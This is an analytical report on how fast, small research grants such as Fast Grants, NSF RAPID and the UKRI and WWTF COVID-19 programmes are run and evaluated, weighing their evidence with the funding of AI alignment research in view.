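# Evidence on fast, small research grants and what it implies for funding AI alignment

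## What fast, small grants are and how their results can be judged

A fast grant is a research grant, usually modest in size, that a funder decides on within days or a few weeks, based on a short application. Funders have long made such grants in emergencies. *Enabling Faster Funding Timelines in the National Institutes of Health*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that argues for quicker public funding, reports that the US National Defense Research Committee reviewed and authorised projects within a week during the Second World War. The COVID-19 pandemic made fast grants more common. *Early stage funding markets for science* (Asparouhova, 2023) describes how Fast Grants, a private programme founded in April 2020, inspired imitators in fields with no emergency, including ageing research and reproductive biology.

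Funders of AI alignment research also make fast, small grants. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable than people. Some funders expect such systems within a few years and think research finished after they arrive will be worth much less. For them, a year of waiting for a grant uses up much of the time available.

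### The ordinary grant cycle

An ordinary grant starts with a call, in which the funder announces the money, the subject and a deadline. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives applicants at least 90 days to respond. Applicants need the time, since an application for an R01, the standard project grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), takes more than three months to write, by the Federation's figures. Schweiger, who surveyed applicants for energy research grants in Austria, found that a new proposal took about 50 working days, and that applicants together spent about 300 person-days for every proposal that won money. These figures imply that roughly one proposal in six succeeded, so the 300 person-days include the work on about five that failed.

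Staff at the funder check that the application follows the rules and then send it to researchers in the field, who score it. In most schemes a panel of reviewers also meets to compare the applications and rank them. At NIH, peer review comes four or five months after the deadline, and most applications reach a second body, the advisory council, at about seven months, as NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council* sets out. (NIAID is the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases.)

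Many funders turn a ranking into decisions by drawing a funding line, a score or rank above which they fund applications. About half of NIH's institutes used such a line, called a "payline", until a new policy took effect in January 2026, according to *Washington Update*, a newsletter from FASEB, a federation of biology societies. Institute directors now weigh the reviewers' assessment alongside the institute's mission, the balance of its programme, the applicant's career stage, geography and the money left, according to Adams, Aklin and colleagues (2026) in *NIH Institute and Center Director Perspectives on Implementing the NIH Unified Funding Strategy*.

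Payment comes last, after checks on conflicts of interest, overlapping budgets and the rules for research on people and animals. NSF generally needs about 30 days for this step when the recipient is a university. Unsuccessful applicants can wait longer than successful ones. NIH (2026) generally sends its automated rejection around 14 months after the council date, nearly two years after the application deadline.

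The total time varies a good deal between funders. NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates* gives 8 to 20 months from deadline to award for applications that succeed on the first try. NSF aims to tell applicants its decision within six months. At the Austrian Science Fund (FWF), the average wait in 2023 ranged from under four months to over eight, depending on the scheme, according to a board summary (FWF, 2023). UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's largest public research funder, took a median of 194.5 days in 2025–26 for projects that researchers had proposed themselves and 127 days for calls on chosen topics. UKRI's *Our objectives and key results 2026-2027* (2026) sets targets of 90 and 60 days for 2031, which are still several times longer than a typical fast grant takes.

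### What a fast, small grant leaves out

Fast grants save time mostly in the middle of the funding cycle. Asparouhova interviewed funders and grantees and found application forms of one to three pages, decisions within weeks or at most a couple of months, and grants usually below $1 million. Individuals can often apply without a university's backing. Impetus Grants' *Results of round 1* reports that this private programme for research on ageing asked for less than a page in its first round and decided on most projects in under three weeks. Public funders have shortened procedures for urgent work, known as rapid-response schemes. In NSF's version, called RAPID, the agency's own staff review proposals without outside experts. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) raised the limit on a RAPID request from $200,000 to $300,000, for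 up to one year of work.

These programmes combine a quick decision, a small sum and a light selection rule, but many schemes have only one of the three.

NIH's R21 grant is small and slow. It offers less than half the money and time of an R01, yet according to the Federation's memo, its application and review are only slightly less burdensome and take at least nine months from start to finish. If a study found that R21 projects yield more good papers per dollar than R01 projects, that would be evidence for making grants small, but not for making them fast.

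Funders can also speed up decisions without dropping peer review. In distributed peer review, the applicants to a call review one another's proposals, so the funder doesn't have to recruit outside referees or convene a panel. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) tested the method with the Volkswagen Foundation on about 140 proposals in the humanities, and decision time fell by more than half, according to RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes to deliver a final decision by over 50%*. Social Science Space's *Could distributed peer review better decide grant funding* (2025) reports that such a process takes six weeks, compared with 13 to 14 for the panel. A UKRI pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53 and 65 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). If these results hold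 up elsewhere, much of the usual delay comes from queueing and scheduling, and a funder could remove it while still having several experts read every proposal.

Large grants can also be rushed. In 2026 a UKRI call gave institutions three days, over a weekend, to bid for up to £1.5 million, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI's three-day research grant call 'unfair on applicants'*. Applicants had to produce a full bid in that time, whereas a fast grant in the sense used here requires very little from them.

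A funder can make selection lighter by using fewer reviewers, reading shorter forms, or drawing lots among applications that reviewers have judged good enough to fund (partial randomisation). These changes can leave the size of the grant and most of the timetable as they were. Private programmes often change how they combine reviewers' opinions. Panels look for consensus, while many fast funders look for a champion, meaning one reviewer who strongly backs the proposal. Suppose three reviewers score two proposals out of ten, giving one 7, 7 and 7 and the other 10, 5 and 4. The first has the higher average (7 against 6.3), but a funder looking for a champion would pick the second. Funders who prefer champions argue that new ideas rarely win agreement. That is plausible, but so is the worry that a lone enthusiast is sometimes wrong.

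A light selection rule can still be strict. According to Impetus Grants' *Round 3* (2023), Impetus funded 34 of 1,050 applications in its third round, or about 3 per cent, compared with the roughly 20 per cent that Asparouhova gives for NIH project grants. At that rate, decisions depend heavily on a quick reading of a short text, and such texts have become less informative. Applications to the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships rose by 142 per cent over the three years to 2025, while the share below the quality threshold fell from 20 per cent in 2018 to 5 per cent in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders 'flooded with AI-assisted applications'*. Better science may explain some of that fall, but some of it is presumably due to better prose.

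Ordinary grant review is getting lighter too. COSSA's *National Science Board Releases Anticipated Merit Review Report* notes that NSF made panels optional in December 2025. NSF now requires two reviewers for a full proposal instead of three, and NSF staff may serve as reviewers. UKRI has announced measures to apply from October 2026, including plans to test a first sift by staff, who could reject an application before any expert sees it. Comparisons of "fast" with "ordinary" funding therefore depend on the year and the funder.

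When a fast programme produces good work, any of its features could be responsible. The money may have come while the question was still open, or the champions may have spotted ideas that a panel's average score would have ruled out. A funder who wants to copy the success needs to know which feature mattered, because speed and review method can be changed separately. For example, a slow funder can adopt a champion rule, and a fast one can hire more reviewers.

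### Quality and direction

Quality means how good the resulting research is. The most common measure is citations, and UKRI's objectives for 2031 include a high global ranking on field-weighted citation impact. This is the number of citations a paper has received divided by the average for papers of the same field, year and type, so a score of 2 is twice the average. The weighting keeps large fields from dominating comparisons with small ones, but it does little to correct for fashion within a field. In an epidemic, a careless early paper on the virus may collect more citations than a careful paper published a year later, partly from researchers refuting the early one. Citations also miss unpublished results. Asparouhova points out that scientists gain little from publishing failed experiments, and a funder that backs risky ideas will have many failures.

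Expert judgement is quicker and can cover software, datasets and negative results, but the experts often know the grantmakers or share their tastes. Later use, such as doctors adopting a treatment or other laboratories relying on a tool, is closer to what most funders want, though it can take a decade to appear. Some funders count follow-on money from larger agencies as an early sign of later use, and Asparouhova warns that this pulls them towards safe projects. Replication is the best test of whether findings are true, but it doesn't measure their importance, since trivial results can also replicate.

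Averages are also hard to interpret because many fast funders expect most projects to fail and a few to justify the rest. One administrator told Asparouhova that they judge the whole portfolio and keep no success rate per project. This is a reasonable way to run a programme, but it makes the programme hard to evaluate. If one grant in fifty leads to a major result, a round of 34 grants has about an even chance of producing none.

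Direction means which questions researchers work on. To judge whether a grant changes it, an evaluator can compare the topics of a grantee's papers before and after the award, or count newcomers to the field. In the third Impetus round, 368 of the 1,050 proposals, or 35 per cent, came from laboratories that had never worked on ageing. This shows a lot of interest in moving into the field, but it is a count of applicants, nearly all of whom received no grant. Papers can also mislead, because a laboratory may describe its existing work in the call's terms or return to its old subject when the money runs out. A change of direction is an improvement only if the new question matters more than the old one and the newcomer can study it well.

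### The counterfactual and the ranking of evidence

Both outcomes need to be compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the research or the researcher without the grant. For example, an immunologist might receive $100,000 from a fast funder in three weeks and later publish a widely used result, when a national agency already reviewing the same proposal would have funded it eight months later. The fast grant then brought the result forward by eight months. That may be most of the value in an epidemic, but close to nothing in a subject where nobody is waiting for the answer. If the agency would have rejected the proposal and the immunologist would then have dropped the idea, the whole result would be due to the fast grant.

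Evaluators can't observe what would have happened without a grant, so they have to estimate it, and the simplest way is to ask the people involved. Asparouhova asked grantees and administrators where they would have applied if the new programmes did not exist, and for rapid grants the usual answer was that they would not have applied anywhere. Impetus's own estimate, which Asparouhova quotes, is more cautious. It suggests that roughly 27 per cent of its first-round projects could not have found money from traditional sources, so nearly three quarters might have done so eventually.

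Kinds of evidence differ mainly in how well they deal with this missing comparison, and reports from founders and grantees deal with it worst. These reports are a decent source for facts such as how many people applied and how long decisions took, and for a young programme they may be the only source. As evidence of a programme's effects, they are biased by selection and gratitude. The Federation's memo lists preprints by Impetus grantees as a sign of high-quality outcomes, but it leaves out the projects that produced nothing and has no comparison group. The memo also argues that the burden of proof should lie with the slow system, because literature reviews in 2007 and 2018 found almost no direct evidence that peer review of grants improves the science. The memo is right that this evidence is lacking, but that leaves both systems unproven.

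Commissioned evaluations are stronger evidence, because an outside team can see the funder's records, including the failures, and interview people who have less reason to be polite. But the funder still chooses the questions, and there is often no group of unfunded researchers to compare with. Small programmes may not be evaluated. UKRI evaluates programmes above £20 million and some others that are strategically important, novel, contentious or likely to be instructive, according to *UK Research and Innovation* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. At UKRI's mean grant of £0.5 million, £20 million would fund about forty awards.

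Statistical studies compare grantees with similar researchers who did not get the grant. Funders pick promising people, who would have done well anyway, so this comparison can overstate the grant's effect. The best studies avoid this problem by comparing applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. These applicants are nearly alike, so a difference in their later work is probably due to the money. This method measures the effect only near the cutoff, not for the strongest applicants. It also requires a cutoff, so NIH's abolition of paylines will make such studies harder to do there.

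Randomised trials give the firmest evidence about causes, because chance decides who gets the grant or which procedure handles the application, so the groups otherwise differ only by luck. Such trials are scarce in research funding, and experiments with funding procedures tend to measure outcomes that are available quickly. The Volkswagen Foundation's comparison recorded how long decisions took and how many hours reviewers spent, but the quality of the resulting research will take years to assess. Randomised trials also rank highest only as evidence about causes, and a result from one field may not carry over to another. For someone funding alignment, a rigorous trial among humanities scholars could be less useful than a rough comparison from a young field working under time pressure.

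## What the founders and recipients of Fast Grants reported

Nearly everything on record about the results of Fast Grants comes from the people who ran it or received its money. The economist Tyler Cowen, the bioengineer Patrick Hsu and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, started the programme in April 2020, when leading virologists were still waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the new virus. In June 2021 the founders published an essay about what they had learned on the website of the venture capital firm a16z. They are franker about failures and doubts than most founders, but they had no group of similar, unfunded researchers to compare their recipients with.

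### A 30-minute form and a two-day decision

The founders wanted an application form that a scientist could finish in under 30 minutes, a decision within 48 hours and money a few days later. They launched the programme about ten days after having the idea, and the Mercatus Center at George Mason University administered it. Applicants had to lead a laboratory or research programme at an academic institution and already be working on COVID-19. According to Fast Grants' web page, *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science*, the project also had to be able to help within six months. Grants ran from $10,000 to $500,000. Recipients could move the money to any other COVID-19 research. In return, they posted their papers as open preprints and sent a short progress update each month.

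The founders expected a few hundred applications and received 4,000 in the first week. Eight days after the public announcement, Cowen reported the first 40 awards, worth about $7 million, in his blog post *Fast Grants, a project of Emergent Ventures against Covid-19, status update* (Marginal Revolution, 2020). By then the programme had rejected nearly 4,000 applications, so about 1 per cent had succeeded. It eventually made more than 260 grants from more than 6,000 applications, a success rate of about 4 per cent. The grants totalled over $50 million, an average of about $190,000 each.

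Some applicants waited longer than 48 hours. Jonathon Maguire, a paediatrician in Toronto, applied on 6 April 2020, was approved on 16 April and had the money on 20 April (Borthwick, 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*). That two-week wait was still far shorter than for an ordinary grant.

The founders relaxed the 48-hour deadline for their second call, which opened that July, and promised an answer within 14 days. They explained on the programme's page that many of the obvious projects were already under way and that closer analysis of proposals would now often be worthwhile. In their essay, they say that they picked "low-hanging fruit". This is an important qualification to the 48-hour model, because a two-day decision is easiest to defend when good projects are unfunded and easy to recognise.

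Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers and drawn from top universities and laboratories, read the applications. Each funded application had at least three readers, but support from one or two was enough if it was strong, under the champion rule described earlier. The founders estimated that each reviewer spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours on the programme. That makes 400 to 800 hours for 6,000 applications, or 4 to 8 minutes of combined reviewing time per application.

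The reviewers presumably didn't spread this time evenly. Suppose they spent two minutes on every application, which would take 200 hours, and the remaining 200 to 600 hours on the best 600. Each of those would have received another 20 to 60 minutes. So the winners may have been read fairly carefully, but most of the rejected applications could have received only a brief look. The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many decisions. They may be right, but finding out would require a second panel to read the same applications at greater length.

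The programme cost little to run. Besides the reviewers, it had four part-time staff, who each worked a few hours a week once it was running, and Mercatus kept less than 3 per cent for overheads. The founders compare this with NIH, where 10 to 20 scientists and officials typically look at a successful application.

### What recipients said the money changed

When the founders asked recipients how much the grant had sped up their work, 32 per cent answered "a few months" and 64 per cent said the work would not have happened without it. Reason's *NIH Awarded More Than 56,000 Grants in 2020* quotes slightly different figures from *Nature* in August 2021. In these figures, 67 per cent said their research would not have been possible without the grant, and about a third said the grant had accelerated it by months.

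Both sets of figures probably come from the same survey. The founders' two percentages, 64 and 32, add up to 96, which leaves about 4 per cent who gave some other answer or none. Excluding those people raises the percentages to 67 and 33, which match the figures in *Nature*. A few late replies could also explain the gap, which is too small to matter much.

The size of the sample matters more, and the founders give percentages without the number of people who replied. If a third of the 260 recipients had replied, 64 per cent would be about 55 laboratories, or a fifth of all the grants, and the answer for the other two thirds would be unknown. Selection, gratitude and the hope of more money may all have raised the figure. The Audacious Project's *Fast Grants*, a 2020 pitch to donors, described the founders' plans to offer follow-on grants for promising early results.

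The founders don't take the 64 per cent at face value. They write that most recipients would quite possibly have found the money eventually, and that, in their best judgement, some important work came perhaps six months sooner because of the grants. The two views are closer than they look, because a scientist who says in 2021 that a project "wouldn't have happened" may mean that it wouldn't have happened in 2020, when it was useful.

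Six months is also about what one would expect from the known delays at other funders. NIH took an average of 151 days to approve a COVID-19 project in 2020, according to the study that Reason describes. A two-week decision therefore saved about four and a half months for a laboratory that would have won NIH money anyway, and more for one that would have had to apply twice. Donors had been promised that projects would speed up by as much as six to nine months, so the founders' later estimate is at the bottom of that range and covers only some of the work.

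Individual recipients make stronger claims. Edward Mills of McMaster University, who received the largest Fast Grant, told Borthwick that no traditional funder would have paid for the drug trial it supported. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, said the same of a project to turn cancer-fighting viruses into COVID-19 vaccines, because the terms of Bell's cancer grants did not allow it. The programme's eligibility rule favoured people who had already moved to COVID-19 research, so Bell's case is a rare documented example of a Fast Grant changing the direction of someone's research.

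Bell and Maguire both later won funding from the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, the national funder. Bell's Fast Grant paid for the preliminary data behind the larger award, so it may have made that award possible. But the later awards also show that a public agency was willing to fund these researchers, as one would expect if the Fast Grants had mainly made the work happen sooner.

The survey also covered research funding in general. Fifty-seven per cent of respondents said they spent more than a quarter of their time on grant applications. Seventy-eight per cent said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing money freely. With that freedom, 81 per cent said they would become more ambitious, 62 per cent would work outside their usual field, and 44 per cent would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely. The founders conclude that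 the funding system, not the scientists, makes research conservative.

These answers show widespread frustration, but they are about a hypothetical change to all of a laboratory's funding. They are weak evidence of how a single $190,000 grant affects the direction of research, especially if the recipient must spend it on COVID-19. People are also poor judges of how bold they would be under other rules.

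### Saliva tests, sequencing and fluvoxamine

The founders' favourite example is SalivaDirect, a COVID-19 test from Yale that uses saliva instead of a deep nasal swab. Swabs and staff trained to take them were scarce at the time. The Yale group compared saliva and swab samples from the same patients and found that saliva was more sensitive and more consistent in detecting the virus. According to the founders, the group could not get timely money from its own School of Public Health. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the test for emergency use in August 2020 (*Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research*, The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2023).

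The Yale test was authorised four months after the funding programme began, which is impressive, and authorisation is a better sign of quality than citations. The difference the grant made is harder to judge. Fast Grants also funded a team in Toronto to compare saliva with swabs, so if the Yale team had stalled, another group might have established the result some weeks or months later.

The second example is genome sequencing, which laboratories use to see which variants of a virus are spreading. The United States was doing little of it when new variants took hold in late 2020. The founders say their grants to several top laboratories "helped enable" a roughly sixfold rise in US sequencing around the start of 2021. That figure comes only from them, and others also contributed to the national total. They also say the grants filled a gap until other funders stepped in, which suggests that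 the benefit was a few months of earlier warning. That could have mattered a lot, but they don't trace any public-health decision to it.

The third example has the best evidence, because other researchers could test the result. In their essay, the founders mention a trial whose interim analysis suggested that a common generic drug might cut hospitalisation by about 40 per cent. The drug, which they don't name, was almost certainly fluvoxamine, an old antidepressant tested in the TOGETHER trial that Mills co-led in Brazil. Two months later, in Marginal Revolution's *New fluvoxamine results from McMaster University (and Fast Grants)* (2021), Cowen announced that trial's fluvoxamine result and called it a "major investment" by the programme.

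TOGETHER was a platform trial, which tests several drugs against a shared placebo group and can add or drop drugs midway. It began in June 2020 with other treatments. In a small St. Louis trial published that November, none of the 80 patients on fluvoxamine deteriorated, compared with 6 of 72 on placebo. In December Cowen listed this and other early signs in Marginal Revolution's *One marginal Covid-19 and Fast Grants update* (2020), asked for both positive and negative data, and said the programme had funded "a further effort". TOGETHER's first fluvoxamine patients enrolled in January 2021. Fast, flexible funding should be well suited to adding a drug to a running trial within weeks.

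The effect was smaller in the full results than in the interim ones. *Effect of early treatment with fluvoxamine on risk of emergency care* (Reis, Moreira-Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared 741 patients on the drug with 756 on placebo. In the fluvoxamine group, 11 per cent went to hospital or spent more than six hours under observation in an emergency unit, compared with 16 per cent in the placebo group. This is a relative risk of 0.68, or a reduction of about a third. Seventeen patients died on fluvoxamine and 25 on placebo, too few to show whether the drug prevents deaths.

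Later trials were less encouraging. Reiersen, Mattar and colleagues (2023), in *The STOP COVID 2 Study*, gave the same daily dose to outpatients in the United States and Canada and found no benefit, with 4.8 per cent deteriorating on the drug and 5.5 per cent on placebo. The trial stopped early because so few people became seriously ill, and it could not detect a moderate effect. Its senior author, Lenze (2021), listed Fast Grants among recent funders, so the programme may have helped to pay for this trial too. A larger US trial with 1,208 participants found that the same dose did not speed up recovery, according to CIDRAP's *High-dose fluvoxamine did not shorten COVID recovery times*. Two trials of half the dose also found no benefit.

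Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy and safety of fluvoxamine in patients with COVID-19*, pooled six trials with 4,711 participants and found a relative risk of hospitalisation of 0.76 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.99). The interval only just excludes 1, the value for a drug with no effect. They left out one of the negative low-dose trials because some of its control patients had taken another active drug. An earlier meta-analysis, *Trial Sequential Analysis and Updated Meta-Analysis of Fluvoxamine on Clinical Deterioration*, found an odds ratio of 0.76 with an interval from 0.56 to 1.03, which just includes 1. Together, these results suggest that fluvoxamine at the higher dose probably prevents some hospitalisations, perhaps a quarter of them, but the evidence is borderline and depends heavily on the TOGETHER trial.

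Ontario added fluvoxamine to its guidelines, Borthwick reports. An NIH panel found the evidence insufficient to recommend for or against the drug, according to Offord in *A Closer Look at the New Fluvoxamine Trial Data*. The US infectious-disease society advised using it only in trials, according to *Healing Treatments in COVID-19 Patients*, a review of the evidence.

The TOGETHER trial was valuable even if fluvoxamine turns out not to be, because a sound negative result on a drug that people are already taking can be as useful as a positive one. The TOGETHER Trial's *Early Treatment of COVID-19 with Repurposed Therapies* (2021) reports that by August 2021 the trial had found no clear benefit from hydroxychloroquine, lopinavir, metformin or ivermectin. For ivermectin, the relative risk was 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.19.

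But the trial is weak evidence for small grants. Mills told The Hospitalist that its total budget was just under $8 million for nine treatments, which is cheap for a trial of 4,000 patients but far larger than the programme's average grant. In their best-documented success, the founders quickly entrusted a large sum to an experienced team.

### Money that waited for ethics boards

The founders also paid for a number of drug trials in the United States and were disappointed that very few took place. They mostly blame institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people before it starts. They write that these boards and the university safety departments that had to approve laboratory work stayed slow during the pandemic. More than a year into the pandemic, US researchers had completed trials of only ten drugs designed to treat COVID-19.

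This limits what a fast funder can achieve. Suppose an ordinary funder takes 150 days to decide, an ethics board takes 90, and a researcher can apply to both at once. The trial can start after 150 days. If a fast funder decides in two days, the trial still has to wait 90 days for the board, so it starts only 60 days sooner even though the grant decision came 148 days sooner. Once the funder decides within 90 days, a faster decision doesn't let the trial start any earlier.

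The founders give no figures for how long the boards took, and the boards did approve some trials. A group at Johns Hopkins began testing a blood-pressure drug in outpatients within two months of its grant, according to The Audacious Project. TOGETHER had approval from ethics boards in Brazil and Canada. Some caution was also reasonable, since even a drug with a good safety record can harm people who are ill with a new disease. Still, the episode shows that a funder who wants fast results has to look at every step a project depends on. Laboratory studies of stored samples depend on fewer steps than trials on patients, so fast money should help them more.

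### Who received the money, and who objected

A large share of Fast Grants went to scientists at the top twenty institutions, with Berkeley, Stanford, MIT and the University of California, San Francisco among the main recipients. Many of these scientists had little or no other funding for the work when they applied. The founders had assumed that scientists at the most prestigious universities would have plenty of money and that most of the good people they funded would be elsewhere. They took the lack of funding as a sign of how badly the ordinary system was failing.

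A less flattering explanation is that reviewers relied on applicants' reputations. They came from top universities themselves and had only minutes for each application. The scoring method left out reputation, but unless a programme hides applicants' names, hurried reviewers of a short form are likely to rely on them. Mills described the same tendency approvingly, praising the programme for investing in people with a history of high productivity. Both explanations could be true, and the list of winners isn't enough to tell them apart.

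The programme did try to widen its reach. It planned to publicise its second call to women and scientists of colour, and one couple's foundation gave $5 million, which funded 23 grants for Canadian researchers. The published list of recipients includes the Berkeley laboratory of Hsu, one of the founders. The award may have been deserved, but public funders have formal conflict-of-interest rules for such cases, and those rules account for some of their paperwork.

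Critics have objected to the speed and to the donors. In October 2020 *The Washington Post* reported that several scientists, including infectious-disease specialists, doubted that such hasty review could produce well-constructed studies, according to a summary by InfluenceWatch, a partisan website. David Peterson, a sociologist at Purdue University, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that very large grants to individuals can be "deeply problematic". Some scientists he had interviewed thought the new donors treated science like taxis or recorded music, as an industry to disrupt without understanding how its different fields work. Others doubted that the idea was new, because NSF has made rapid-response grants since 1990.

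Supporters reply that science has tried too few ways of giving out money, and that private experiments can show public agencies what is possible. Also, $50 million is about a thousandth of NIH's yearly budget, which is a fair answer to the worry that billionaires will steer science as a whole. It is less convincing within a small field, where a few donors can supply most of the money and decide which questions people study. Mills, who admires the programme, doubts that large agencies could copy it, because it depended on leaders who wanted to disrupt the system.

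Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, welcomed the experiments but complained that reforms of science are usually well-intentioned and lack good evidence that they work. He has friendly ties to the programme. His centre received a Fast Grant, and he sits on the board of a reform group whose largest backers are Collison and his brother. Despite his call for proper evaluation, no independent evaluation of Fast Grants appears to have been published since 2021.

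### Why 356 papers are hard to interpret

By June 2021, the founders had found about 356 papers on Google Scholar that credited Fast Grants, or about 1.4 per grant. Several appeared in *Nature* and *Cell* and were cited many times. However, the programme chose productive laboratories that were already working on an urgent subject, COVID-19, and would have published a good deal anyway. Scientists also thank every funder who contributed, so the same paper can count as an achievement for four or five programmes.

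Counting papers gives a grant credit for all the work in each one, even work done before the award. One of the founders' own highlights is an example. Gordon and colleagues mapped how the virus's proteins attach to human ones, identified 332 such interactions and used them to look for existing drugs that might work. The abstract, which Fast Grants reprints, puts the pandemic's toll at over 2.3 million infections and 160,000 deaths. The world passed those numbers around 19 April 2020, a few days after the first awards, so most of the laboratory work must have been finished before the money could have made much difference to it. The grant may have helped with the follow-up.

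A better test is possible because the programme rejected more than 5,700 applications and its software kept the reviewers' scores. An evaluator could compare the recipients' later papers, patents and trials with those of applicants who nearly won. This would be harder than at an agency with a funding line, because under the champion rule average scores alone did not decide who won. The evaluator would have to match applicants by their pattern of scores, for example by comparing proposals that each had one strong supporter and two doubters. The evaluator would also need to ask unsuccessful applicants whether they found other money and how long it took, which would directly test the founders' estimate of six months.

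## Evaluations of public emergency research programmes

Public agencies also funded researchers quickly in 2020, some on a far larger scale than Fast Grants, and a few later paid outside evaluators to assess the results. Like many commissioned evaluations, these did not compare funded researchers with similar applicants who received nothing, so they describe what happened much better than they show what difference the money made.

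### UKRI's 818 new awards

UKRI commissioned the largest evaluation from the consultancy Technopolis. *Impact evaluation of UKRI's R&I funding response to COVID-19* (Kolarz, Rosemberg and colleagues, 2023) examined 818 new awards worth £354 million and 376 existing projects that had changed their aims to study the pandemic. The new awards averaged about £430,000, roughly three times the average Fast Grant. The evaluators surveyed 692 lead researchers, of whom 320 (46 per cent) replied. They also interviewed 15 experts, including government scientific advisers, and the leaders of 27 projects. A data company counted papers and citations.

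Researchers produced tools and advice sooner than papers. Among those who expected each kind of output, 60 per cent had produced a research tool, method, database or model within six months of starting, 39 per cent had created a product or process, 39 per cent had advised policymakers, and 26 per cent had published something, including preprints. About a third had published nothing when they answered the survey in 2022.

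Seventy per cent of respondents said they had produced results faster than in their earlier awards, 14 per cent saw no difference and 16 per cent said they had been slower. UKRI has no data on how quickly ordinary awards yield results, so the comparison relies on researchers' memories. It also does not separate the effect of fast funding from the choice of projects, because UKRI had asked for work that could deliver within about 18 months and 83 per cent of respondents built on existing partnerships.

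Funding was sometimes slow to arrive. About a quarter of respondents called the wait for a decision or for the start of the award a major barrier, and another third called it a minor one. The Treasury had to review a business case before UKRI could move its budget, and launching an emergency call on UKRI's computer systems took weeks. Sixty per cent of respondents also had trouble securing approvals such as ethics clearance, which also frustrated the founders of Fast Grants.

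Papers from the programme averaged 69 citations each, compared with 31 for all COVID-19 papers with UKRI funding and 25 for all those with British funding. Both comparison groups include the programme's own papers. Without them, the averages fall to about 22 and 20, so the programme's papers were cited roughly three times as often as the rest.

This gap probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The programme included a famous drug trial and early work on the Oxford/AstraZeneca vaccine, and a few such papers can raise an average. Other British funders also helped pay for 80 per cent of the programme's papers. The comparison group was very broad because the analysts searched the full text of papers for words such as "COVID-19". They admit that this could include a paper that mentioned the pandemic only to say that its fieldwork took place during a lockdown.

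The programme's papers also reached policymakers quickly. About 13 per cent appeared in policy documents, after an average of 77 days. For UKRI-funded papers from 2017 to mid-2019, the figures were 0.2 per cent and 228 days. Governments were looking for research on COVID-19, so some of this difference reflects the subject rather than the funding.

The analysts also found 8,105 COVID-19 papers from UKRI grants outside the emergency programme, more than four times the 1,867 from inside it. Even allowing for the broad search, many researchers seem to have turned to the pandemic with money they already had. UKRI helped by letting some projects change their aims within days or weeks, which usually takes much longer. This is better evidence on whether researchers change direction than the Fast Grants survey, in which scientists only predicted that they would change their research if they could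 spend freely. It also suggests that a funder can sometimes redirect research quickly without making new grants.

The estimate of value for money is much weaker. The evaluators could not value the results of more than 800 awards, so they started from the total benefit of reopening schools and businesses sooner. They assumed that, without research, pupils would have lost two thirds of a year of learning instead of one third. They valued the difference at £1.67 trillion, using a published model of how lost schooling reduces national income over 80 years. They added £53 billion for reopening the economy sooner, based on a comparison with Northern Ireland, which had lighter restrictions in late 2020 and a smaller fall in output.

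Kolarz and colleagues then credited UKRI with either 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of the total, which gives a benefit of about £17 billion or £1.7 billion, 49 or 4.9 times the cost of the programme. They describe these percentages as a device, not an estimate, and concede that one could argue for zero. The total is so large that any share above about 0.02 per cent makes the calculated benefit exceed the cost. The calculation shows that the stakes were high, but it can't show how much UKRI's research contributed.

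### Ten days in Vienna

The Vienna Science and Technology Fund (WWTF), a small private non-profit funder, moved much faster than UKRI. It commissioned Technopolis to evaluate the results in *Evaluation of WWTF COVID-19 Rapid Response Call* (Warta, Dudenbostel and Pöschko 2023). On 22 March 2020, six days after Austria's first lockdown began, the fund wrote to the heads of universities and research institutes. They sent in ideas of about five lines by 24 March and three-page applications by 27 March. The board approved the grants on 1 April, and projects could start the same day.

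The fund received 41 applications and supported 24 of them, at a total cost of just over €1 million. Sixteen projects received the maximum of €50,000 or close to it. The 59 per cent success rate understates the competition, because each institution could submit only one to three proposals and some universities had to choose from as many as 50 ideas. In effect, rectors carried out the first and most selective round, and their only method was to ask colleagues.

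A jury of six then scored the applications, with two members reading each one. The fund chose jurors for their knowledge of areas such as public health, economics and innovation policy, rather than asking specialists in each project's field. The relevance of the data counted for 30 per cent of the score, the need to collect them at that moment for 30 per cent, readiness to start and need for the fund's money together for 30 per cent, and a connection to Vienna for 10 per cent. The applicants' track records served as a proxy for scientific quality, which was not a separate criterion.

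The money went mostly to established researchers who were extending existing work. The fund required applicants to cover 35 per cent of a project from their own resources, and on average they covered 68 per cent. Nineteen of the 24 project leaders were men. Several people told the evaluators that such a short deadline favours researchers who already have a half-finished idea and know whom to call. However, a few institutes that normally do basic research used the money for applied work against the epidemic.

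The projects produced 83 publications, and 23 of the 24 teams won further funding. At least nine projects contributed directly to managing the epidemic. Some helped develop Vienna's gargle tests, in which people rinsed their mouths at home or school and a laboratory tested the liquid for the virus. These results look very good for €1 million, but the teams' other funders and employers paid for much of the work.

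The evaluators also interviewed two applicants whom the fund had turned down. Both had still done their research successfully, but later. Two people are a tiny sample, and both had already passed their institution's own selection, but their experience is consistent with the Fast Grants founders' view that quick money mainly makes work happen sooner. In Vienna an early start was valuable in itself, because researchers could not wait until the summer to survey people during the first weeks of lockdown.

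Warta and colleagues heard almost no criticism of the programme. That may reflect gratitude as well as merit. One of the six jurors also used to work for Technopolis. The evaluators are more cautious about the method than about the results, and recommend that the fund use the ten-day procedure in acute crises and keep its usual international peer review otherwise.

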